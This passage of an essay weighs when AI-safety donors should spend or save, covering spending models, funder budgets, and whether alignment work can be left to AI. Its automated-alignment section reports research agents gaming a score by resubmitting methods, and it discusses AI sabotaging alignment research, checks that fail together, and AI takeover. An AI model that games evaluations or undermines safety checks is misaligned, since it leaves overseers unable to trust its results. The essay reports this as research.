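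The two-period example shows how much such a mistake can matter. Suppose the foundation expects other donors to add, in the second period, as much money as it has at the start. If the window can't close, it should raise the share it spends in the first period from a third to a half. If the other donors then fail to appear, it does about 1% less good than it could have. If *p* is 50%, it should spend everything in the first period, and it does 18% less good than it could have if the other donors fail to appear.

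AI safety is again waiting for new money from a few sources. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next $40 billion a year of giving depends on two companies going public. These companies have real revenue, which makes a collapse like FTX's less likely, but a fall in AI share prices would hit many of the field's donors at once.

### Newer models

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) describes a simpler model for his own charitable fund. This time he assumes that his money will be useless after the singularity, the point at which advanced AI transforms the world. He can't tell whether the compounding effects that early gifts can have matter more than the better information available for later gifts, so he wants to give the same amount every year until the singularity.

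A donor who knew the date of the singularity would give 20% of his starting wealth a year if it were five years away, and 10% if it were ten. If he thinks the two dates are equally likely, he manages half his money under each plan, giving 15% of his starting wealth a year for five years and then 5% a year for another five. If the singularity comes at the five-year mark, a quarter of the money is still unspent.

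With a full probability distribution and a median of seven years, he should give about 20% of his starting wealth in the first year and less each year after. With a ten-year median, the first-year figure would be roughly 14%, compared with 5% in his 2021 model. The two models differ in other ways, but the gap is further evidence that the value of leftover money kept the earlier figure low.

The new model leaves out investment returns. A commenter, OscarD, thought this a serious omission because funds that bet on AI might return 50% to 100% a year. Dickens answered that he assumes 5% after inflation, which would barely change the results. He argued that other investors can also see which funds have done well, and that shares that have risen unusually fast for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. His spending schedule would, however, be badly wrong for a donor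 who could earn 50% a year.

Economists have begun to model the same problem inside AI companies. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks when a company should use its computing power for safety research during an 18-month period of rapid progress. If that computing power would otherwise serve customers, it is usually best to make the ratio of safety research to customer use higher early in the period than later. In Gan's scenario this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These percentages come from assumed risks and are not forecasts.

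Starting early helps in this model because the danger continues throughout the period, so knowledge gained in the first month protects people in every later month. In Cook and Corlouer's model, preparedness matters only on the day AGI arrives. A donor who expects AI to cause serious accidents before then has a reason to spend early that Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out.

A related paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), gives two reasons for waiting. Knowledge gained early loses more of its value before the later, more dangerous models exist, and those stronger models can also make safety research more productive. Neither paper shows how fast a donor should spend a fund, since a company's computing power grows and becomes available differently from an endowment.

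### What funders were spending by 2026

In 2022 Cook and Corlouer estimated that AI safety funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year. Their figure for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was a little under 3%. They assumed it intended to spend at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion on AI, and divided its $80 million of AI grants in 2021 by that sixth.

Coefficient Giving has since increased its spending on technical AI safety, security and building up the field, from $168 million committed in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. His personal fortune and their foundation together held about $21 billion in late 2025, according to Forbes India. If we again assume that one sixth of that is available for this work, Coefficient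 Giving committed about 10% of the available money in 2025 and expects to commit at least 29% in 2026.

| Share of the $21 billion meant for AI safety | Rate in 2025 ($351 million) | Rate in 2026 ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 10% | 29% |
| One half | 3% | 10% |
| All of it | 2% | 5% |

One could pick figures from this table to argue that the field spends too slowly or too fast. The couple have not said what share of their money is for AI, and most of their past giving went to other causes, chiefly global health. Some of the money also comes from other donors, who gave more than $200 million through Coefficient Giving across all causes in 2025. Commitments also differ from spending because grants can be paid over several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, will receive its grant of more than $70 million over two years, and the forecasting group Epoch AI will receive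 $68 million over three.

Coefficient Giving cites two reasons for spending faster: transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donors may follow. Coefficient Giving thinks money that organisations receive today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because they need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well. It also says staff time is now the main limit on its impact, a constraint that the models of 2021 and 2022 leave out.

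The expected wave of new donors has affected its other giving too. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation is bringing forward its giving to global health, partly because it expects the new donors to make good opportunities scarcer. This is the opposite of Trammell's model, where the patient funder waits because other donors will run out of money. For AI safety, the argument depends on the new donors arriving.

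Other funders are smaller, but several are growing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million.

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than any of them and spends a much smaller share of it. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) puts its stake in OpenAI at around $130 billion and its planned giving for 2026 at $1 billion or more. The minimum is about 0.8% of the stake, and only part of it will go to AI safety. It is still more than a hundred times the $7.6 million the foundation gave away in 2024. But nearly all the foundation's wealth is in one AI company, and the shares could lose much of their value before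 it spends the money.

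## Which problems can be left to advanced AI

The spending models assume that people do the research. If AI systems can soon do it faster and more cheaply, the engineer might do more good by leaving some problems to them and working on something else. That would be a form of punting, though the wait might last only a few years.

### The case for leaving work to AI

According to William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), each year running an AI of a given quality gets about ten times cheaper, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on. If both trends last, the amount of research AI systems can do will grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%.

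Estimates in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* imply that about 600 people were working full-time on catastrophic AI risks in 2025. If AI systems matched their combined output in three years, and that output then grew 25-fold a year, the systems would do about 116,000 researcher-years of work over the following two years. The 1,800 researcher-years that people did in the first three years would be about 1.5% of the total.

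This assumes that companies use all that labour on the field's problems, and that more labour can replace slow experiments. Neither is certain. But MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the argument for some kinds of work. For example, someone who searches by hand for new drugs today makes a difference only until AI can search much faster. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, but want a few people to become experts in it now.

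### Why some work can't wait

Some problems will arrive before AI can help solve them. A group that already runs a government or an AI company might use moderately capable AI to seize complete power. Others could not use a more capable AI to restore the balance later, because the same group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, since a takeover is easier with help from powerful people.

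The best chance to deal with some other problems comes long before the problems themselves. Governments are setting norms and laws on autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many drones countries build much later. Once a rule is in place, an advanced AI adviser may be able to suggest a better one but unable to get anyone to adopt it.

Long lead times are another reason to start early. Politicians usually serve terms of several years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or years. The people in charge when very advanced AI arrives may therefore be the ones voters and company boards choose now. They will also need time to learn enough to make good decisions, and AI may not speed up their learning much.

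Agreement can also be easier while nobody knows who will end up with the power. Suppose the United States and China are equally likely to be first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Each values power by the square root of its share, so the first fifth matters much more than the last. If the winner takes everything, each country's expected value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the winner must give the loser 20%, it is 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.67, so both should sign. But after winning, a country gets 1 by keeping everything and only 0.89 by sharing. The agreement therefore has to bind the winner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

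AI might shorten some of these delays. The same essay describes AI diplomats that could exchange secrets, find a deal and then forget everything except its terms. That could make bargaining much faster, but parliaments would still have to ratify the result. The arguments show only that waiting for AI could fail, so someone who wants to act now still needs a reason to think she can change a weapons law or the choice of a chief executive.

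### Getting AI help sooner, and to more people

People can also work now to make AI useful earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data on a problem, turning vague worries into well-defined questions, and building the software an AI system would need to work on them. They think gaining even a few months could be enormously useful.

How useful preparation is depends on the deadline. Suppose a decision is due on a fixed date and AI could help only in the last three months before it. Preparation could extend that to six months. If AI labour grows 25-fold a year, the extra three months would increase the total help by only about 45%, because most of the labour comes near the end. The gain is much larger if the help would otherwise have arrived just after the decision.

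A government may also be unable to use AI that already exists. In early 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models available to the public. Before a crisis, governments could change their purchasing rules, arrange secure access and train staff. Decision-makers also need time to learn when to trust AI advice. AI companies could design advisers that challenge a politician's views instead of flattering her.

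MacAskill and Moorhouse want a wide range of people to have access to advanced AI, because a small group with exclusive access would be hard to hold accountable. They make an exception for dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons. The two aims can conflict, because it is harder to control how an AI system is used when more people have access to it.

### A test for a particular task

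Anyone who is thinking of leaving a task to AI can ask four questions:

1. When must the solution be working?
2. When will trustworthy AI help be available for this kind of work?
3. How much time will people still need after the AI has done its part?
4. Who will control the AI, and will they use it for this task?

The first three answers determine the time to spare, which is the number of years between the arrival of AI help and the need for a solution, minus the remaining human lead time. If the result is negative, at least part of the work has to start before the AI help arrives. If it is positive, the task can wait, provided the people who control the AI want it done.

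Faster AI progress does not always make it safer to leave a problem to AI. It can bring forward both the AI's help and the date by which the solution is needed, while a parliament or a construction crew takes as long as before. Suppose that at the expected pace, AI help arrives in four years, the solution must work in seven, and people need two years after the AI has finished. That leaves the AI one year to do its work. If progress were twice as fast and halved the first two periods, the solution would be needed in three and a half years but could not be ready in less than four.

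| Pace of AI progress | AI help arrives | Solution needed | Human lead time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 8 years | 14 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| As expected | 4 years | 7 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Twice as fast | 2 years | 3.5 years | 2 years | −0.5 years |

Someone with very short AI timelines may have more reason to start the slow parts of a task now.

The answers will be uncertain, so it helps to put probabilities on them. Say the engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will finish a task in time if the people who control it try, and a 70% chance that they will try. Leaving the task to AI then has a 56% chance of success. Her own work makes a difference mainly in the other 44% of cases, so it is worth a little less than half as much as it would be if AI could never help. If a task that AI can't take over would do more good than that, she should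 switch to it.

### An agreement on space resources

In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. They noted that the last significant agreement had lasted almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. If they are right, action is needed when diplomats write the rules, which could be long before anyone can mine an asteroid at a profit.

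AI can already help draft a treaty, but AI that can give reliable advice on the consequences of settling space may not arrive before the negotiations end. Governments will also need years to agree on a treaty and ratify it. The country with the best AI may also be best placed to seize resources in space, so its AI would be advising an interested party. The basic agreement therefore looks like work for people to do now. Delaying the talks would give AI more time to help, but agreement could become harder as it becomes clearer which country will lead.

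Some questions can wait, such as how to divide up other star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring broad international consent before anyone sends a mission beyond the Solar System, which would leave the harder question of how to divide them to later people with better advice. They also suggest rules that would take effect only after a trigger is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's. Governments might accept such rules now because the restrictions would seem remote.

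### Physical protection against pandemics

Protection against pandemics includes masks, air filters and the factories that make them. People could need these before AI can protect everyone from a dangerous virus, because AI that helps someone design one might arrive first. MacAskill and Moorhouse list highly destructive technologies among the problems that may arise before superintelligence can help.

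The answer differs for designing the equipment and for building it. Suppose that at the start of 2027 people would need two years to design a better air filter, while an AI system available from 2029 could do it in a month. Making and installing enough filters takes three years either way, and the threat arrives at the start of 2031. (These dates are invented.)

- If people wait for the AI design, the filters are ready in early 2032, a year too late.
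- If people design the better filter themselves, they also finish in 2032.
- If people start making existing filters immediately, they finish in 2030, a year early.

So the design work can be left to AI, but not the building. AI could still improve the filters afterwards. Waiting for the AI design would work if AI-run factories could cut the three years to one, but a donor who relies on this is betting that AI will speed up construction as well as research.

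The same distinction applies to drugs. Even if AI finds the promising molecules, somebody still has to test them in patients and manufacture them. Who controls the AI matters less here than for space, since almost everyone wants protection from a pandemic. A government might still protect its own population first, though.

### A technical alignment problem

There is now some direct evidence of what AI can do in alignment research. In the first of two Anthropic experiments, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) to find the best way for a weak AI to train a stronger one. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that in seven days, two people recovered 23% of the performance lost by using a weak teacher. The agents recovered 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the winning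 method on one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

The second experiment covered a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained a model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and tried again.

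The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closed. According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of that gap, depending on the fault. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computers used for training, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result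 is stronger evidence that agents can search cheaply through many methods than that they have better ideas.

The agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The agents had six days, $3,000 of AI use for each paper and additional computers for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

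The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but they showed poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

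Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But a second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did well in Anthropic's August experiment, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks. Anthropic's researchers had already decided what to measure, while Kirgis and colleagues left that to the agents.

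Newer results support this. Between August and November 2026, 35 laboratories let 936 agents write one study each, mostly about AI. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that the agents' studies scored higher than recent human papers on rigour, but only 20% introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, notes that people still chose the topics and budgets. Overall novelty ratings were close, at 7.05 out of 10 for the agents and 7.45 for people, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). But the ratings came from two AI judges, which may be poor at recognising new ideas. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an October study of how people direct research agents, also found that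 human researchers still mattered most when choosing ideas.

These limits may not last long. Companies have released stronger models since the summer, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Zvi, *AI #195*). Anthropic has also told investors that AI may "imminently" and dramatically accelerate its progress (Zvi, *AI #193*).

For now, the test gives different results for different parts of alignment research. AI can already help with a known fault that has a good measure, in days and at a price even an outsider can afford. The engineer shouldn't spend three years looking for a slightly better cure for sycophancy. Her plan to write software for safety experiments is also at risk, since the agents could do nearly all the engineering. She would probably add more by discovering faults nobody has measured, or by checking whether the existing measures predict how a model behaves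 in real use. Chen and colleagues say their agents have nothing to work towards when a fault has no benchmark.

### Does this assume that the AI is already safe?

One objection to giving alignment research to AI is that an AI with harmful aims could sabotage the research meant to correct them. If we already knew how to build an AI without such aims, we would need much less of its help.

The usual reply is that people can build trust in steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan before criticising it. People start with an AI that can do useful experiments but is weak enough for them to check that it isn't secretly working against them. They use it to help test a slightly more capable successor. If the evidence is good enough, the successor helps to test the next one. People hand over more of the research each time, so the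 first AI doesn't have to know how to align a superintelligence.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has a similar aim. Transformer reports that he doesn't think people are ready to align AI smarter than they are. He thinks it is "much easier" to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

Some work also requires little trust in the AI doing it. If an agent proposes a training method, people can run it and test the result without relying on the agent's explanation. This is one reason Chen and colleagues consider it comparatively safe to leave known, measurable faults to advanced AI.

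The experiments include one small step of the kind the plan needs. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved version closed 65% of the measured gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So a weaker AI can help align a stronger one on ten known faults, but the experiment doesn't show whether the weaker AI would detect a fault that nobody had thought to measure.

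Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if every AI in the chain is honest. Judging whether a new model is safe often means answering questions on which people's judgement is unreliable. An AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice. In physics, later experiments usually expose such mistakes, but with a sufficiently dangerous AI, the first sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

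They also worry that many studies could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%. Studies by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions.

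The August experiment may have had this weakness, because Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and reviewed the suspicious cases. Agents were caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The true rate could be higher if the model tends to miss its own kind of cheating. Chen and colleagues say that the agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

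Small risks also add up over a series of safety checks. If each check has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. To have a 95% chance that all ten are right, each check would have to be about 99.5% reliable. Proceeding in steps therefore helps only if people can measure how reliable the checks are and stop when they aren't reliable enough.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to start measuring this now. Researchers could hide errors in a collection of papers and see whether reviewers using AI can find them. They could also give non-experts problems that they would find hard to solve but a specialist could easily mark. People can't leave all of this work to AI, because they need the results to decide which AI to trust.

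## Whether donors should hold their money until AI speeds up AI research

If AI will soon make research far cheaper, a donor could keep her money and buy the research then. MacAskill recommended this to large donors in 2026. He and Tom Davidson, his colleague at Forethought, made the case in the podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. Forethought describes the episode as an informal conversation about early-stage research.

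### The case for waiting

MacAskill and Davidson think that a donor who takes advanced AI seriously should expect her investments to grow enormously, plausibly to 10 to 100 times their value, because the stock market doesn't seem to have priced it in. They also expect each dollar to achieve more later. Charities grow slowly today because hiring is hard, and AI that can fully replace human workers would remove that obstacle. A donor could then direct AI researchers to work on pandemic defences, computer security, or neglected subjects such as population ethics (how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist).

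Holding money until AGI arrives would not help a donor if the money then became useless. MacAskill and Davidson argue that AGI is not a hard deadline for spending, and that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. They expect that anyone who adapts faster than large institutions will, for a time, find "crazy philanthropic bargains".

They say the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and MacAskill would still fund the best opportunities available now, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He most favors grants that will let a donor give more, faster and more effectively when the time comes.

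If a foundation spends 5% of its fund on preparation, it will have 5% less to spend later, whatever the investment return. The preparation is worthwhile if it makes the remaining 95% do at least 5.3% more good. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, is preparing in this way for a surge in donations. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the charity has secured investment for a supply chain of phones costing about $15 each, to reach many more people.

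MacAskill and Davidson also discuss objections to their argument. New donors could crowd out the ones who waited, heavy spending could attract grifters, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities to do good. A donor's values could drift while she saves, though she could guard against that by irrevocably giving her money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. MacAskill worries that giving well on a large scale may depend on learning from one real-world result after another, and that no amount of AI labour can speed this up.

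### The reply from Manifund

Carol N (2026), writing in August for the charitable funding platform Manifund, argued in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that large donors should spend much more before the end of 2029. According to her, a draft by MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current charitable budget by then, while Manifund thinks 30% to 50% would be better. Forethought had shown the draft to Manifund and a few others, so the 5% figure comes from MacAskill's critics, and he may have revised it since.

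For a foundation with $20 billion, one side recommends spending about $1 billion and the other $6 billion to $10 billion. Spread evenly from August 2026, those totals come to roughly $300 million a year and $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion a year. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, has already moved towards the higher figure. Its planned commitments for 2026 alone equal about 5% of its main backers' wealth, which is well above the draft's pace even allowing for other donors' contributions and multi-year grants.

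Carol N accepts that AI investments could do very well, but her main argument is that the donors most likely to fund the same causes already own them. Many hold shares in Anthropic or OpenAI that they have promised to give away but can't yet sell. If one donor's AI investments grow tenfold, theirs will too.

She also argues that organisations need calendar time. A new group has to work out what to do, find out whether anyone wants it, and earn trust inside and outside the group. Donors need time as well, because they learn by giving money away and checking what happened. MacAskill shares this worry, but they disagree about how serious it is. Her evidence is thin, though. She says going quickly from small grants to huge ones doesn't work very well, but her only example is the billionaire MacKenzie Scott, and she doesn't explain what Scott got wrong.

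Carol N's last argument is that people may have lost control by the time MacAskill's donors are ready to spend. He suggested that donors might even let an aligned AI run their foundations. To her, waiting until AI is even better and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. She would rather expand the use of AI for good while people still have some power. For example, they can now influence who governs during the explosion. She expected campaigns to spend $20 billion on the 2026 American elections, which donors who read her post in August and decided to wait have already missed, and probably a lot more in 2028.

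The two sides disagree less about grants that prepare for later giving. Carol N thinks these are "quite similar" to ordinary grants made today, since almost any grant to a young organisation helps it use more money in future. If she is right, MacAskill's exception could cover much of the spending she wants. They would still have to agree on how many such grants are good enough.

Both organisations have a financial interest in whether donors wait. Manifund moves donors' money to projects, and the post suggests, not very seriously, giving $100 million to its own programme. Forethought also seeks donations, and advice to wait could cost it some, although its research on the intelligence explosion might qualify as the preparation MacAskill wants donors to fund.

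### What a tenfold return is worth

By the break-even rule, waiting is better if the chance that the window closes is below 1 − 1/G. If a tenfold investment return were the only thing that changed, G would be 10 and a donor could accept up to a 90% chance of closure. With a hundredfold return, she could accept up to 99%. Hardly any forecast about AI would then put the chance of closure high enough to justify giving now.

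But G also depends on what other people spend. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that an extra dollar does half as much good when total spending on the problem doubles. For a donor whose own giving is a small part of the total,

G = *R* × *A* / *F*,

where *R* is her investment return, *F* is how many times larger total spending has become, and *A* is any gain in what her dollars can buy that other donors don't share.

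| Investment return (*R*) | Growth in total spending (*F*) | Her own advantage (*A*) | G | Waiting pays if the chance of closure is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 3.3 | 70% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | never pays |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | never pays |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 2 | 50% |

A tenfold rise in competing money therefore cancels a tenfold return. In Carol N's more extreme example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all charitable funding for her cause, or wait until she has $10 billion. By then, another $100 billion a year will have become available and grown tenfold, so she will be adding $10 billion to $1 trillion, and her share will have fallen from half to about 1%.

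In that example, others' giving rises a thousandfold, from $1 billion to $1 trillion a year. A factor of ten comes from the rise in AI shares, which the donor's own gains offset. The remaining factor of a hundred comes from people who now give little or nothing giving much more. So the example depends much less on the stock market than on whether those people keep their promises and support the same cause.

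Cheap AI labour strengthens the case for waiting less than one might expect. If AI lets every donor's dollar buy ten times as much research, our donor gets ten times as much for her money, but so does everyone else. With logarithmic returns, each piece of research is then worth a tenth as much, so her donation does no more good than before. To gain from waiting, she has to use AI better than other donors do, so the case for waiting depends heavily on MacAskill and Davidson's claim that some donors will adapt faster than large institutions. Cheap labour would also help more if it opened up new problems on which nobody had done the easy work.

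The dispute over whether AGI is a hard deadline matters less than the one over competing money. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Suppose its arrival closes the window. With G at 10, waiting is worth 4 times as much as giving now if money becomes useless after the window closes, and 7 times as much if money keeps half its usefulness. With G at 1, the figures are 0.4 and 0.7. She should therefore wait if G is 10 and give now if G is 1, whichever view of the deadline is right. The deadline question would change her decision only if G were between about 1.4 and 2.5.

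The answer can also reverse depending on how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. If the good done by total spending grows with its square root, a tenfold rise in spending makes an extra dollar only about 3.2 times less useful. With a tenfold return, G is then 3.2, and waiting is better unless the window is more than 68% likely to close. Someone who thinks AI safety could absorb enormous sums without running out of good projects should therefore be more sympathetic to MacAskill's view.

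### Can a donor count on the return?

Recent history supports MacAskill's view. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) puts Anthropic's value at $183 billion in September 2025 and about $350 billion by early December. The company went public in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion. Investors who held their shares from December until the listing made a large return, though somewhat less than the fourfold rise in the company's value, because it issued new shares during that time.

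Repeating this gets harder as the company grows. For a buyer at the listing price to earn a tenfold return, Anthropic would have to be worth $15 trillion. A hundredfold return would require $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. An intelligence explosion might enlarge the economy enough to allow that, but then the donor's return would depend on an event that may also close her window. As with the AI profits in the earlier example of a fifty-year wait, she should count the return only in the futures where she can still use it.

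A commenter on the Manifund post doubted that anyone could treat such returns as known in advance. If beating the market were that easy, he wrote, everyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should instead start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. He owns as many AI shares as he can get, he added, but considers that very different from assuming how they will perform. Manifund answered that obvious choices such as Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia had done far better than the market, and that picking them took no special skill. It objected instead that charitable giving would grow even faster than such investments.

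In the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, two members of the AI Futures Project discuss why popular AI shares might underperform and explain their plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Such a delay would give donors more time, but it could also reduce the returns they are waiting for.

### How much new money is coming

Anthropic's listing has made part of the expected wave of giving measurable. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion privately. Each of its seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, and its 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. The founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, a commitment worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL. Anthropic also matches employees'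 gifts of shares and plans to put 5% of its own shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a new Public Benefit Fund.

The money will take time to arrive. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and then they have to choose what to support. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He thinks, though, that the sense of danger and promise around AI should make these donors act more urgently. Kumar Garg, who runs a non-profit that matches funders with scientific projects, said that putting charitable money to use is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

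Not all of it will go to AI safety, either. The Associated Press report mentions hopes for global health, animal welfare and extreme poverty, and at least one co-founder is due to give to a children's savings programme. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving across all causes. Manifund's figure of $100 billion a year is much higher. Neither figure is a good measure of the competition facing a donor who funds only AI safety.

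The proportion of the money that goes to AI safety makes a large difference. Charitable spending on AI safety in 2026 will be roughly $1.2 billion, based on the main funders' plans. The table assumes that the price of AI shares rises tenfold, that Ransohoff's $37 billion a year rises with it, and that existing funders spend the same as now.

| Share of new giving that goes to AI safety | Growth in AI safety funding | Waiting pays below this chance of closure (logarithmic returns) | Waiting pays below this chance of closure (square-root returns) |
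|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 times | 59% | 80% |
| 10% | 32 times | never pays | 44% |
| 50% | 155 times | never pays | never pays |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A tenth seems a cautious guess for people who built a company around the dangers of AI, and in that row waiting is better only if returns diminish slowly and the window will probably stay open. MacAskill could reply that the table leaves out any advantage a well-prepared donor would have in using AI. But with logarithmic returns, that donor would need to get more than three times as much from each dollar as her competitors to break even in that row, even if the window were certain to stay open.

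Funding also grows more for some kinds of work than for others. One contributor to the discussion of *The funding conversation we left unfinished* expects donors who still own AI shares to favour charities that fit their own interests and views. Campaigns to pause AI development, for example, may receive little of the new money. An outside donor to such a campaign has less reason to worry about crowding, but the companies and investors who oppose regulation will also have more to spend if AI shares rise.

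### Giving before the new donors arrive

The case for giving early doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Some donors were already making that case in 2025, when Anthropic's listing was only a possibility. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. A supporter with $200,000 can give it all now or split it equally between the two years. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9% or next year's by 1%. If returns are logarithmic, she would have to turn that $100,000 into about $900,000 within a year to do as much good by waiting.

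A charity also finds it easier to grow in steps, because people hired this year can supervise next year's recruits. An early gift may therefore make the later $10 million more useful as well. It also gives the charity more choice about when to hire, since it can save some of the money for next year.

People who own shares in AI companies have a further reason to sell some and give now. AI safety donors as a group have much of their wealth in the same few companies. If those shares rise, the field will have plenty of money and an individual's gains will matter less. If they fall, donors will all have less to give, and money from someone who sold early would be particularly valuable. Very high returns would probably also mean that AI was advancing fast, and donors may then regret not having given sooner.

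Selling shares and giving the money away are separate decisions. An employee who wants to keep betting on AI can move her money from one private company into several public ones, whose shares she can sell quickly if a good opportunity comes up. But if she puts the money in an American donor-advised fund, she can't take it back out, even if she later decides that a political campaign is the best use of it. Money in these funds can generally go only to charities, and the law limits how much lobbying those charities may do.

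There are two good replies to the case for giving early. One is that a donor will probably know more next year. Say she thinks that a dollar for her favourite project does as much good now as $1.50 would do next year. If the project is certain to remain her favourite, she should wait only for a return above 50%. But suppose there is a one-in-four chance that she will have found something twice as good by then. An unrestricted dollar next year is then worth $1.25 spent on the present favourite, and a return of 20% is enough to justify waiting. (The numbers are invented.)

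Under Hoeijmakers's distinction, future knowledge is a reason for a donor to wait only if she would gain it without paying for it. But much of what donors will know in a year depends on somebody funding work in the meantime. A donor could fund research on the question she is unsure about. She might also learn more from choosing a few grants now than from waiting.

The other reply is that good projects may be scarcer than money. If large funders could already spend far more but can't find or check enough proposals, another million dollars won't achieve much. Coefficient Giving says staff time is now its main limit, which supports this reply. But grant-makers and founders take time to train, so the shortage is a reason to fund more of them soon, and it will get worse if the new donors arrive before these people are ready. The shortage is therefore a better argument against tripling the budgets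 of existing groups than against giving early.

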